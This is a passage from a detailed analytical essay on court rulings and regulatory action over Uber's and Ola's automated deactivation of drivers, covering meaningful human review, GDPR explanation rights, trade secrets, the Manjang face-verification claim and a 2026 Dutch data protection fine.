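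A court can sensibly look for a hearing, partly because the driver knows whether one happened. A driver in London knows whether Uber phoned, but not how long an employee in Kraków looked at a screen. A hearing can also bring out an innocent explanation for a driver's many cancellations, such as passengers at an airport repeatedly going to the wrong pickup point.

A review can be meaningful without a hearing, and holding one does not make it so. One reviewer might clear a driver from location records alone, while another might hold an interview only to read out the accusation and write down the denial. BDK Advokati's account does not suggest that the court asked what Uber and the driver had discussed, or whether the interview could have changed the result.

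Finally, Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, then used that conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently. This would have been the most informative evidence. If the team examined 10,000 flags, 3% of them were wrong, and reviewers noticed only half of the wrong ones, the team would still have cleared 150 drivers. A company whose reviewers exercise any judgment should therefore be able to find some examples. Uber would pick the most flattering ones, so the total number of drivers cleared would be better evidence, and it would at least show that employees could overrule the software.

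Biber also lists the team's location in Kraków among the court's considerations. The location is weak evidence against Uber, since reviewers in London could rubber-stamp decisions too. Distance matters only if it keeps reviewers from contacting drivers or understanding local conditions.

### How the burden fell on Uber

In Dutch civil cases, a party that relies on a fact normally has to prove it. A driver who invokes Article 22 relies on the decision having been solely automated, so the driver might be expected to prove that nobody at Uber really reviewed the case. ADCU complained that the 2021 ruling put this burden on drivers. On appeal, the lack of evidence of real review counted against Uber.

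Article 150 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure allows a different division of the burden of proof if a special rule or fairness requires it. The GDPR's accountability principle in Article 5(2) and the related Article 24 could be such a special rule. In the lecture slides *Webinar Basiscursus AVG & UAVG*, the Leiden law professor Zwenne (2023) contrasts these provisions with Article 150 and asks whether the appeal judgment partly reversed the burden of proof.

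Zwenne also cites an Amsterdam District Court ruling against Facebook from about three weeks before the appeal judgment. The court held expressly that the GDPR departs from the ordinary rule, so Facebook had to prove that it had properly informed its users. The court also noted that most of the relevant facts lay within the company's domain. Most of the facts about the work of Uber's risk team likewise lie within Uber's domain.

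The appeal court may not have gone as far as reversing the burden of proof. Dutch judges can require a party that holds the relevant facts to support its denial in detail, without formally moving that burden. On this reading, the vague messages and the privacy notice made the drivers' claim plausible, and Uber then had to answer with more than a description of its procedure. If the evidence were evenly balanced, Uber would lose under a reversed burden, but the drivers would lose if Uber only had to give details. In April 2023 Uber had offered so little that it would probably have lost under either reading.

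Both approaches seem fairer than the district court's in 2021, because only Uber has the records. The burden was also fairly light, since Uber won against one of the four drivers with a single undisputed statement about an interview.

### Does missing proof of good review prove nominal review?

Uber's failure to produce evidence of real human review doesn't prove that the review was nominal, though it can make that more likely. How much more likely depends on whether Uber would have produced evidence if its reviewers had exercised real judgment.

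Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge starts with a 50% probability that a company's review was real and 50% that it was nominal. The judge thinks a company with real review would produce convincing evidence 80% of the time, and a company with nominal review 10% of the time. If the company produces nothing, the probability that its review was real drops to about 18%. But if the judge thinks a company with real review would produce such evidence only 40% of the time, the probability drops only to 40%, and the judge learns very little from the missing evidence.

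Uber might have said little even if it had a good process. It had won in 2021 with a general description and may have expected to win that way again. It was reluctant to reveal anything about its fraud detection. The deactivations dated from 2018 to 2020, and reviewers may have kept few notes.

But the drivers had now expressly challenged the human review, so Uber knew its description was in dispute. Uber could also have described its reviewers' training, or said how many drivers they had cleared, without telling fraudsters anything useful. The missing evidence is a fairly good reason to suspect that the reviewers rarely changed an outcome, but it can't establish how they handled any one of these three cases.

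A court still has to decide the case, and it is reasonable to rule against the only party that could have supplied the facts. But people later cite the ruling as if it had established what happened in Kraków. For example, *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the union ADCU, says the appeal court found the review to be "nothing more than a symbolic act". WageIndicator reports that the court found Uber had not shown the review to be much more than that.

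Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", including "meaningful human review", which the previous court had acknowledged. It added that the rulings concerned only a few drivers, deactivated between 2018 and 2020 in very specific circumstances.

The earlier ruling doesn't help Uber much, because the district court had accepted a description that nobody contested. The point about scope is better, since the appeal judgment doesn't establish anything about Uber's reviews after 2020, when the company may have changed how its team worked. However, Uber had described its general procedure, which used the same software, team and protocols for everyone. Other drivers it deactivated for fraud without an interview during the period the case covered could probably have pointed to the same gaps.

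### The companion judgments on Uber's data and Ola's scores

On the same day, the court also decided two appeals about access to data, one by six drivers against Uber and one by three drivers against Ola. The three judgments are easy to mix up. The deactivation judgment is ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793, the Uber data judgment ends in 796, and the Ola judgment ends in 804. WageIndicator also gives the number 793 for the Uber data judgment, and its summary of the deactivation judgment ends with findings that match the 2021 ruling, which the appeal court overturned.

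The main question in the data appeals was whether the software affected drivers seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. In 2021 the district court had found that the way Uber assigned rides and set fares had no significant effect on drivers. The appeal court disagreed, reasoning that Uber applies its pricing system to every passenger a driver carries, so drivers face "successive decisions" that determine their income. It found that the system, "taken as a whole, affects the drivers to a considerable extent". A driver may not notice if the software lowers a fare by 40 pence, but over 4,000 trips a year this comes to £1,600.

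The court therefore ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data and profiles to set fares and allocate work. According to TaxiPoint, Uber also had to disclose its internal profiles of drivers and the performance tags attached to them. The district court had refused the drivers access to such tags.

In the Ola case, the drivers had asked for information about the fraud probability score, the earnings profile and the allocation of rides, according to WageIndicator. The district court had treated the fraud score and the earnings profile as mere profiling. The appeal court ruled that calculating fraud scores was automated decision-making, and ordered Ola to provide meaningful information about how it used the score and the earnings profile to allocate work and fares. The ruling ended the odd result of 2021, when Ola had to explain its deductions but not its fraud scores.

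After the rulings on pay and ride allocation, the Dutch foundation Stichting WIE International began a collective action against Uber in 2026. In its summary of the writ, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation argues that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention and that none of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. It seeks compensation for people who have driven for Uber in seven countries since December 2020.

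The foundation hired economists at the consultancy Oxera to estimate the losses. They concluded provisionally that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. The British figures were 66.7% and £5,337. These estimates come from one side and rely on data from drivers who requested their own records, who may well be unhappier with their pay than others.

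### Who is entitled to an explanation

The three drivers who won the deactivation appeal were entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on all three judgments, reports that the court required Uber to disclose the factors it had taken into account and their respective weight "at an aggregate level". In the Ola case, the court added that the information must be complete enough for the person to understand the reasons for the decision. Metikoš reads the court as requiring an actual explanation of the decision, whereas some scholars had argued that the GDPR requires only a general description of how a system works.

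But the court restricted this right to solely automated decisions. Article 15(1)(h) is ambiguous, and the court relied mainly on the English and French versions to read it narrowly. Metikoš finds this unconvincing because those versions also allow the broader reading. The Austrian data protection authority had adopted the broader reading in 2020, when it granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated.

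Software had also flagged the driver whom Uber interviewed, but under the narrow reading this driver had no right to learn the logic behind the flag, because the interview made the decision a human one. This gives platforms a good reason to talk to drivers before deactivating them, but also a reason to make the conversation as short as a court will accept. The SCHUFA ruling, eight months later, might help a driver in this position argue that the flag itself was the decision.

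### The trade-secrets argument and the penalties of October 2023

Uber and Ola had also appealed, arguing that they could keep the workings of their fraud detection secret. Uber repeated its warning that disclosure would help fraudsters evade detection and said it would also help competitors. The court rejected the argument. It held that the exception in Article 15 of the GDPR limits only the right to a copy of one's data, so it does not cover information about automated decisions, BDK Advokati reports.

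A broader exception in Dutch law lets a company refuse a request if refusal is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others. The court found that a complete refusal was neither, since the companies could disclose part of the information and still protect their secrets. According to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers whose member Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer, the court found the secrecy disproportionate when weighed against the harm of unexplained dismissals and penalties.

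That left open how much a platform may withhold if it discloses something. Three drivers returned to the Amsterdam District Court later in 2023, saying that Uber had still not given them the required information. On 5 October the judge agreed that this was true for two of the drivers. TechCrunch reported the ruling in *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023).

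Uber had given these two drivers no information about the automated flags. According to ADCU, Uber had sent them more information about the human review and argued again that the deactivations were not automated. The judge refused to reopen that question. If the review was only symbolic, as the April judgment had found, the flag was in effect the decision, and the drivers needed to know how Uber's software had produced it.

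Uber had told the third driver much more. The flag was based on the number of cancelled rides for which the driver received a fee, the number of completed rides, and the ratio between them over a given period. This driver had collected cancellation fees on a disproportionate number of rides within a short time. The driver wanted to know the threshold. Uber objected that disclosing it would make it "childishly easy" to commit fraud just below that level, and the judge agreed.

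This compromise is reasonable. A driver who knows the three quantities can check whether Uber counted correctly and can explain individual cancellations. But without the threshold, the driver can't tell whether Uber applied its rule correctly, or whether the rule is so strict that it would flag many honest drivers who work at busy airports.

Uber's penalty for telling two of the drivers nothing was €4,000 a day. By then it owed them €584,000, or 146 days' worth. Uber asked the judge to cap the penalties, but the judge refused, writing that they could give Uber enough incentive to comply. The judge also suspected, but did not treat as proven, that Uber was "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to avoid revealing its business and revenue model.

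In 2021 the same court had set no penalty for delay because it trusted Uber to comply voluntarily. A penalty of €4,000 a day would come to about €1.5 million a year, a lot for two drivers but not much for Uber. It is unclear whether Uber appealed or paid.

Uber told TechCrunch that the court had confirmed that its human teams carried out the review, and that these teams were specially trained to spot behaviour that could affect rider safety. The first point does not answer the drivers, because they never claimed that no employee had opened their files. The second partly addresses the appeal court's question about qualifications. But inflated cancellation fees have little to do with rider safety, and a reviewer trained to recognise fraud may still be bad at recognising a mistaken flag. As of October 2023, no judge in the case had assessed whether any of the three drivers had committed fraud.

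### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which it decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment.

The court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot just hand over a complex formula. Explaining to what extent different personal data would have changed the result may be enough.

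If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. A member state may not set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

This supports the Amsterdam court's rejection of complete secrecy and adds a procedure for harder questions such as the cancellation threshold. Uber could now show the threshold to a judge, who could check whether Uber had applied it correctly and whether disclosing it would help fraudsters. The suggestion about different data is more difficult for Uber, because telling a driver that three fewer cancellations would have avoided the flag would more or less disclose the threshold. The court said only that such information could be sufficient, so a platform may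 be able to explain its decision in another way.

Two later findings about Uber's deactivations came from outside this litigation. In May 2025 the Dutch National Contact Point, which handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, closed a separate complaint against Uber. According to the OECD, the contact point found that Uber's deactivation practices fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and effective grievance mechanisms. The contact point can issue recommendations but not fines. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber over accounts that, according to CNIL, were blocked without any human review.

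## A courier locked out by face verification

The Amsterdam courts judged Uber's reviewers without seeing any of their work. A case in England produced more evidence. During two years of litigation, Uber disclosed a log of one courier's identity checks, the rule that closed his account and the steps his complaint had gone through. Pa Edrissa Manjang had delivered food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire since November 2019. He believed that software had failed to recognise his face and that nobody had looked at the photographs. Uber later said that the software had recognised him every time and that its staff had made the mistake.

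### Fourteen hours of messages

According to the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd* (2022), Manjang received an email at 9.13 pm on 30 April 2021 that permanently closed his account and accused him of sharing it "on multiple occasions". A message at 11.56 pm gave another reason: he had failed a face check, and Uber could not verify that the photo showed him. He denied sharing the account and replied that "your algorithm by the looks of things is racist". He thought this was probably why the app asked him for selfies several times a day.

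At about 1 am Uber told Manjang it had sent his request to the relevant team. Just before 9 am it repeated its decision, now citing "continued mismatches". Manjang asked for a human to review the photos. At 10.58 am an agent called Ken answered that Uber would never discriminate, that Manjang would not get a phone call, and that the decision stood. Ken also said that Uber had reviewed the account and that the reason for the decision was repeated flagging for improper use of the app.

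These reasons are compatible, since a face that doesn't match is some evidence that the account is shared. But Manjang could not tell which selfie had failed or what the improper use was, so he could only insist that the photos were of him.

### How the check works

Uber introduced its selfie checks in Britain in 2020, using Microsoft software. *Face verification* compares a live selfie with one stored photograph to test whether they show the same person. (Searching for a face among many stored ones is a different task, a distinction Uber drew in its defence.) In a typical system, the software first looks for a usable face in the selfie. It then converts each face into a list of numbers, scores how similar the two lists are, and accepts the selfie if the score reaches a threshold.

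Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and a courier's badly lit selfie scores 0.74. The software rejects it, although the courier is genuine. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 would let this courier in, along with more impostors. Neither of the tribunal's main judgments in the case gives Uber's threshold or any of Manjang's scores.

Even with a low error rate, the risk of a wrongful rejection grows as a courier takes more selfies. If software wrongly rejects one genuine selfie in 1,000, and the errors are independent, a courier who takes 43 has about a 4% chance of at least one wrongful rejection. At five in 1,000, the chance is about 19%. Any difference in error rates by skin colour therefore matters. Manjang's lawyers cited research that they said showed more errors for people from ethnic minorities. Another union, the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain, claimed in a separate case that Uber's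 algorithm was five times more likely to cause the dismissal of darker-skinned workers, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Union battles Uber over face-technology system* (2021).

Uber let couriers choose a computer check or a human one. In the human check, three specialists compared the photos, and the courier failed if at least two decided that the photos did not match or that the selfie was a photo of a photo. Three reviewers also checked any selfie that the software rejected. After a first failure, Uber asked whether the courier had used a substitute, which it allowed if the courier registered that person. A later failure led to deactivation, which the courier could ask an Incident Response Team to review.

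### Uber's account of what went wrong

Uber's log covered 43 checks between September 2020 and late April 2021. Manjang chose the computer for 36 and passed them all. He chose human reviewers for the other seven and passed six. On 1 December 2020 the reviewers decided that his selfie did not match. Four days later Uber asked him to register a substitute, and when he did not, it recorded a first verification failure. If the selfie did show Manjang, he had no substitute to register.

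Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd* (2023) describes two parts of Uber's system. "Bounce" flagged logins when a change of device, together with the time and location, suggested that more than one person was using an account. The "McFly" rule closed any account with four such flags and one past failed identity check. Uber said that Manjang had four flagged logins on 28 and 29 April, which, with his failed check from December, met the conditions for closing his account.

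Uber argued that the deactivation was not fully automated because people had judged the December photo, or at least because couriers could always choose a human check. The argument is weak because the December reviewers decided only whether two photos showed the same person, not whether to close an account in April, and they could not have considered logins that had not yet happened. By Uber's reasoning, a rule that automatically closed accounts after three customer complaints would involve human judgment, since people write complaints. The judge referred in passing to the deactivation as automated but left the mix of human and automated decisions to be determined at trial.

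Uber restored the account on 16 September 2021, four and a half months after closing it. It said it had tried to confirm the December failure but could no longer view the selfie for privacy reasons. Staff later recovered the photo and concluded that, although dark, it "likely did match". For a while, the failure counted against Manjang even though nobody reviewing it could see the evidence. Restricting access to old selfies protects couriers' privacy, but a failure should arguably expire when reviewers lose access to the photo behind it.

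A single failure in 43 checks is too little evidence to conclude that the software was better than the reviewers. If both were equally likely to make an error, that failure would still fall among the seven human checks about 16% of the time.

Manjang also said the log was incomplete. He said when a selfie failed, the app asked him for another, and the log left out the failed attempt. Uber's witness, Carlo Bruschetti, said that in those cases the check had not worked, for instance because the selfie was unclear, and that these failed checks had no effect on the account. Both could be right. If the software often failed to find a usable face in a dark-skinned courier's selfies, the courier would have to keep retaking them, but the log could still show a perfect pass rate.

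### Why reviewers with both photos can still fail

A reviewer who can see both photographs has some advantages over a similarity score. The reviewer can notice that the courier has grown a beard or is standing under a streetlight, and give more weight to features that these don't change. If unsure, the reviewer can also ask for another selfie, which takes almost no effort.

The selfies that software rejects are disproportionately dark and blurred, so reviewers get the hardest cases. When Uber reviewed the December photo again, after Manjang had threatened legal action, its answer was still only "likely". The best answer in December would probably have been that the photo was too dark to judge.

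Most people can recognise a friend in a poor photo, but they make many more mistakes when they compare two photos of a stranger. Manjang's lawyers argued that people have particular difficulty with faces of another race, and asked Uber about the reviewers' ethnic makeup and training. Using three reviewers helps little if a poor image misleads all of them, or if they all have difficulty with the same faces.

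Reviewers who see only selfies that the software has rejected know its verdict before they look, which can bias them toward agreeing with it (automation bias). A platform could reduce this bias by mixing in selfies that the software accepted and hiding its verdicts. By Uber's account, this bias doesn't explain the December error, because Manjang had chosen a human check. Time limits make all of these problems worse.

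### Support staff without the records

After the deactivation, Manjang asked for a person to compare the photographs. David Tan, Uber Eats' head of courier operations for the UK and Ireland, wrote to him in May 2023 that only the first email had been automatic and that humans had been involved in the later messages. However, first-level support had passed his complaint to second-level support, and neither had sent it to the Incident Response Team, an omission Uber called human error.

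The support staff had no access to the face-check records, so they could not have compared the photos or seen that the log contained one failed check rather than "continued mismatches". Uber also admitted that it could not determine what review, if any, supported Ken's statement that it had reviewed the account.

A company is unlikely to admit to a much clearer example of nominal review than this. In Uber's defence, its procedure sent such complaints to a different team, and one mishandled case does not show how often this happened. But two levels of support failed to pass on an explicit request for human review, and Manjang stayed locked out for months. By then several people, including the December reviewers, had handled his case, but by Uber's own account none of them had decided whether four odd logins and one dark selfie justified closing the account.

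Uber's public statements described a better process. During the 2021 dispute with the other union, Uber promised "robust human review". After Manjang's case ended, BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reported Uber's assurance that it does not make such decisions "without oversight".

### The tribunal claim and the settlement

Manjang brought his claim in autumn 2021, alleging indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, and the drivers' union ADCU funded the claim, according to the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. Uber asked the tribunal to strike the claim out, which would have ended it without a trial. It argued that the log disproved his case by showing that the software had never failed him. An Uber spokesperson also told UKTN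 (2022) that automated face verification was not why he had lost access.

In July 2022 Employment Judge Frazer refused Uber's application. The log was "only one piece of the puzzle", the judge wrote, and Uber had produced neither its written procedures nor any documents about the April logins. The judge also let Manjang argue, as an alternative, that human checks put black couriers at a disadvantage. In October 2023 the judge reconsidered these decisions at Uber's request and confirmed nearly all of them. Unlike the drivers in the 2021 Amsterdam case, Manjang contested Uber's description of its process, and the judge wanted full disclosure and witnesses before deciding whether to believe it.

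The tribunal had scheduled a 17-day hearing for November 2024, but the parties settled first. Moss (2024), in *Uber Eats settles driver’s facial recognition discrimination claim*, reported in March that the sum was undisclosed. Manjang still works for Uber Eats.

Moss also wrote that "ethnically-biased facial recognition technology" had led to the suspension. No tribunal found this, and if Uber's log is complete, the claim is wrong about the deactivation. The settlement isn't much evidence either way, since a company might pay to avoid a long hearing and bad publicity even if it expected to win. Without a trial, it was never established whether the software or the reviewers were biased, whether anyone else had tried to use the account, or why Uber asked Manjang for five identity checks in the three days before it closed the account.

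The reason for the reinstatement is also unclear. Manjang's counsel said that Uber had acted after seeing publicity about the case. Uber said in its defence that the press reports had only drawn its attention to a reinstatement that had already happened. It claimed legal privilege over the circumstances, so the tribunal never examined them.

A trial would probably not have settled whether the deactivation was solely automated under data protection law. Uber argued that the tribunal had no power to rule on breaches of the GDPR, and Manjang's counsel said he was not asking it to act as the data protection regulator.

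### The Dutch National Contact Point's statement

Three weeks before Manjang lost his account, the International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers (IAATW), a federation of drivers' organisations, had complained about Uber to the Dutch National Contact Point. The complaint covered seven countries, including Britain. The contact point assessed whether Uber had met the OECD's guidelines, which expect a company to identify and address the risks its business creates for people. It does not rule on individual deactivations.

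In its final statement of 21 May 2025, the contact point accepted that a platform may need to block accounts, according to ERI's *Analytical Brief on Dutch NCP Cases*. But because blocking can cost drivers their livelihood, the contact point expected Uber to treat deactivation as one of those risks, whether or not drivers are employees. It also found shortcomings in transparency, non-discrimination and grievance mechanisms, which the OECD summary links particularly to the risks of algorithmic decision-making and "alleged racial bias".

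The word "alleged" matters because the summary does not report a finding that Uber's face checks are biased. A company can fail to deal adequately with a risk of discrimination even if nobody has shown that its software discriminates. *Due Diligence and the Solo Self-Employed*, a commentary (van der Neut, 2025), likewise refers to a risk of discrimination from using AI in deactivations.

The contact point recommended that Uber explain clearly what it expects of drivers and why it deactivates them. It also said that drivers should have "a legitimate grievance mechanism where they can appeal against the deactivation decision", as quoted in IAATW's *Landmark Statement by the Dutch Government Recommends Uber Address Issues with Wages* (2025). Both could have helped Manjang, but an appeal that ends with someone like Ken would satisfy a loose reading of the recommendation on appeals. A Panamanian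 member of IAATW praised the contact point for recommending human review, although the recommendations IAATW quotes do not mention it.

Uber's response is known mainly through its opponent, IAATW. According to IAATW, the contact point cited Uber's claims about partnerships with unions that were not part of the complaint. Such unions might help a driver appeal, but this does not show that the person hearing the appeal can see the evidence. IAATW also says that Uber would not take part in mediation. According to the OECD's more neutral account, both sides accepted the offer of help but could not agree on the terms.

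The contact point can only make recommendations, but van der Neut suggests that drivers might use its statement in civil cases to argue for a particular standard of care. The contact point planned to check after a year what Uber had done about the recommendations.

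## The 2026 Dutch fine on Uber for suspensions without a reviewer

The National Contact Point could only make recommendations to Uber, but the Dutch data protection authority can impose fines. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000 over decisions about drivers that Uber's software had made without human involvement. The authority therefore did not have to judge how good Uber's reviewers were, unlike the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in 2023.

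### From a French complaint to a Dutch fine

The case began in France on 12 June 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL on behalf of 21 Uber drivers, according to the Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' decision on an earlier fine, *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023). Another 151 drivers joined later, and LDH filed a further complaint that September. The official summary of the 2026 fine gives the total as 171 drivers rather than 172, with no explanation for the difference.

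Sources give different starting dates for the case. *Uber : 825 millions d'euros d'amende pour la suspension automatique de chauffeurs* (Clavey, 2026) dates it to 2021, when LDH accused Uber of banning drivers by sending automatic and "strictly identical" messages. *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), a press release by the Swiss association PersonalData.IO, dates the complaint to 2019 and names Brahim Ben Ali as the drivers' leader. The dates 2020 and 2021 are probably both right for different parts of the case, since the CNIL mentions a complaint in 2020 that LDH supplemented in 2021. The 2019 date is harder to explain, and the regulator's dated record is more reliable than a press release written seven years later.

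PersonalData.IO, which had helped the drivers obtain their data from Uber, concluded that Uber deactivated drivers automatically, without warning or any chance to appeal. The identical messages alone did not prove this, but a data protection authority can demand a company's internal records and check what happened before it sent the messages.

The CNIL passed the complaint to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters leads the investigation and shows its draft decision to the other authorities concerned. The Dutch investigation began in April 2021, according to *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*, a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing on an earlier fine.

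The French complaints led to three fines. The first, €10 million in December 2023, was for poor transparency, which made it harder for drivers to find out how Uber had treated them. The authority found, for example, that drivers had to click through menus with unhelpful names to request their data, and that Uber explained the data to French drivers only in English. Uber argued that the drivers' licensing exam tests English, but the authority pointed out that a candidate can pass with a bad English mark. The second fine, €290 million in July 2024, was for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate protection.

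The fine for automated decisions came six years after the first complaint. None of the money goes to the drivers, but Paul-Olivier Dehaye, founder of PersonalData.IO, told Reuters that the group was preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

### Which decisions the authority examined

The fine covers blocks for suspected fraud and for low customer ratings. The table combines the regulators' summaries with Uber's response, as reported by Sterling, the Reuters journalist who reviewed the decision.

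| Reason for the block | Temporary suspension | Permanent deactivation |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | The authority found no human involvement. Uber says these suspensions were usually brief. | The published summaries do not list these decisions among the violations. Uber says a human always reviewed them. |
| Low customer ratings | The authority found no human involvement. | The authority says software sometimes made the decision alone. Uber says it never did. |

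The suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares and accepting trips with no intention of completing them. Software can detect a detour by comparing the route with the shortest one, but it may not have data on the reason, such as a bridge closed by police or a passenger's request to stop at a pharmacy. A reviewer who can phone the driver may learn the reason in a few minutes.

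A reviewer can also help when the problem is a low rating, though this is less obvious because the passengers have already judged the driver and the software only calculates an average. The average can hide the reason for a low score. Suppose the threshold is 4.6, an invented figure, and a driver averages 4.59 over 500 trips. If two passengers had given five stars instead of one, the driver would have been above the threshold. A reviewer might discover that both were angry because the driver had refused to carry a child without a child seat.

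The authority also found that Uber had not given drivers enough information. The European Data Protection Board lists this as a breach of Article 13 of the GDPR, which covers what a company must tell people when it collects their data. A spokesman for the authority said more specifically that Uber had not sufficiently explained the reasons for deactivations, which prevented drivers from properly understanding and challenging them (Newman, 2026, *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations*). A privacy notice that mentions automated decisions might fix the general lack of information, but a driver who wants to contest a suspension for detours also needs to know which trips Uber objected to.

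### Whether software closed accounts for good

The authority says that software sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings, but Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivation decisions.

However, Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone. That would imply that it once did, but the article paraphrases Uber on this point, so the wording may be the journalist's and not much of a concession by Uber.

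Uber said in a written statement that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (Associated Press, in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). This does not settle the matter either, because those policies could be the automatic temporary suspensions, which Uber does not seem to deny.

The two sides may also mean different things by human review. In Manjang's case, Uber argued that a deactivation was not fully automated because people had judged one of his selfies months earlier. It could make an equally weak argument about ratings if, for example, an employee had warned the driver before the software closed the account. It is unclear whether Uber's denial rests on anything like this.

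Uber argues that the fine is disproportionate, saying that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That works out to about €6.5 million per driver, but the count covers only one year of the period and excludes all temporary suspensions, whether for fraud or low ratings. The authority has not published a total, so outsiders cannot calculate a meaningful fine per driver.

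Uber closed 126 accounts a year over ratings, or about one every three days. Even if each review took an hour, one employee could have done a year's worth in a little over three weeks. This makes Uber's claim that people reviewed these cases easier to believe, but if they did not, Uber can hardly argue that there were too many to review.

Sources also differ on the period. Gore-Langton and the AFP report in Gulf News, *Uber fined nearly $1b over driver account deactivations* (2026), give 2020 to 2022. The European Data Protection Board, the Associated Press and Reuters give 2018 to 2022. The longer period is almost certainly correct, because the Board's summary is official and the Reuters journalist had seen the decision.

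### The unpublished decision and the appeal

The authority's records could probably settle the dispute about permanent deactivations, but The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reported on the day the authority announced the fine that neither side had published the full decision. The Board's summary of 8 October links only to the authority's announcement. The official summaries and the few quoted sentences available to outsiders do not show what evidence convinced the authority that no human took part.

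Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision as of 8 October. Because the fine is a punishment, the authority will normally have to prove the violations, and any doubt should be resolved in Uber's favour. In the 2023 civil case, by contrast, Uber lost partly because it had produced little evidence about its reviewers. If Uber can produce case files in which a named employee decided to close an account over ratings, a court could overturn the finding on permanent deactivations. The findings on temporary suspensions would stand, though the court might then reduce the fine.

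Large GDPR fines are often reduced or overturned. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, a digital advertising trade publication, found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced so far had been annulled in court or were still being challenged. Uber is still contesting its Dutch fines from 2023 and 2024.

### How large the fine is

For violations of this kind, the GDPR allows a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the ceiling was

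0.04 × €44.5 billion = €1.78 billion.

The fine is about 46% of that ceiling and 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, or a little under seven days of revenue. The summaries do not show how much of it was for the automated decisions and how much for the missing information.

The maximum fine depends on turnover in the year before the fine, not in the years of the violation. A company that grows during a long investigation can therefore face a much larger fine for the same conduct. This is defensible, since a fine based on Uber's smaller turnover in 2018 might not deter it in 2026. But it makes the size of the fine a poor measure of how much harm drivers suffered.

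The fine is large compared with the cost of reviewers. At an assumed €40 an hour and one hour per case, €825 million would pay for more than 20 million reviews. A platform that expected a 5% chance of such a fine would still save money by paying for up to about a million reviews.

At the same wage, a one-minute nominal review costs about 67 cents, so a platform that expects regulators to look only for cases with no human involved can avoid most of the risk cheaply.

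### No reviewer and a symbolic reviewer

The fine and the 2023 appeal are easily confused in press reports because both concern Uber, fraud and automated decisions. The appeal court considered permanent deactivations for fraud. Uber said its risk team had taken part in those decisions, but the court held that Uber had not shown that the team's work was more than symbolic. The Dutch authority considered earlier blocks, for which it found no reviewer, and deactivations over ratings.

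Software could flag a driver for fraud on Monday and suspend the account with nobody involved, and on Thursday two employees could look at the file and make the suspension permanent. The fine concerns the first decision, while the appeal judgment concerns the second. If the employees had investigated properly, Uber could lose on the initial suspension and still win on the permanent one.

The fine concerned suspensions that no human reviewed, so it is weak evidence about whether Uber's reviewers use their judgment. It does show that Uber's general assurances about human review can be true of permanent deactivations but not of suspensions. The statement "We do not permanently deactivate drivers for fraud without human review" can be true even if no human saw thousands of suspensions.

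Proving that no one reviewed a suspension is also easier than proving that a review was nominal. If Uber had assigned an employee to each suspension, the authority would have had to find out what that employee saw and could change, which its 2025 guidance covers.

### Whether a later review can repair a suspension

Uber's best defence of automatic suspension is that it is only a precaution. The software stops a possible fraud, a person then looks at the case, and the driver loses the account only if the person agrees. Banks similarly freeze a card after an unusual payment. If the suspension is short and the review is good, the final decisions may be as accurate as they would be if a person reviewed each case before the suspension.

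This defence is strongest when waiting is dangerous, as when a stranger may be using the account. It is much weaker for the decisions in this case. A driver who takes detours costs passengers money, which Uber can refund once a reviewer has confirmed the fraud. A low average rating has built up over many trips, so another day of driving while someone reads the complaints will rarely matter. (A report of dangerous driving is different, but it would justify suspending the driver whatever the average was.)

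The authority treated the suspension itself as a decision, and a later reviewer cannot give back the lost working days. Uber could repair more of the harm by paying drivers their usual earnings for those days, but it has not mentioned such payments in any of its public responses to the fine. Even with this compensation, a driver who had missed a rent payment in the meantime might be worse off.

A few drivers could have suffered most of the harm even if the suspensions were "usually brief", as Uber says. For example, if 95 of 100 suspensions lasted one day and the other five lasted 60 days, those five would account for 300 of the 395 lost days. To evaluate Uber's claim, one would need to know how long the longest suspensions lasted and how many of those drivers Uber eventually cleared.

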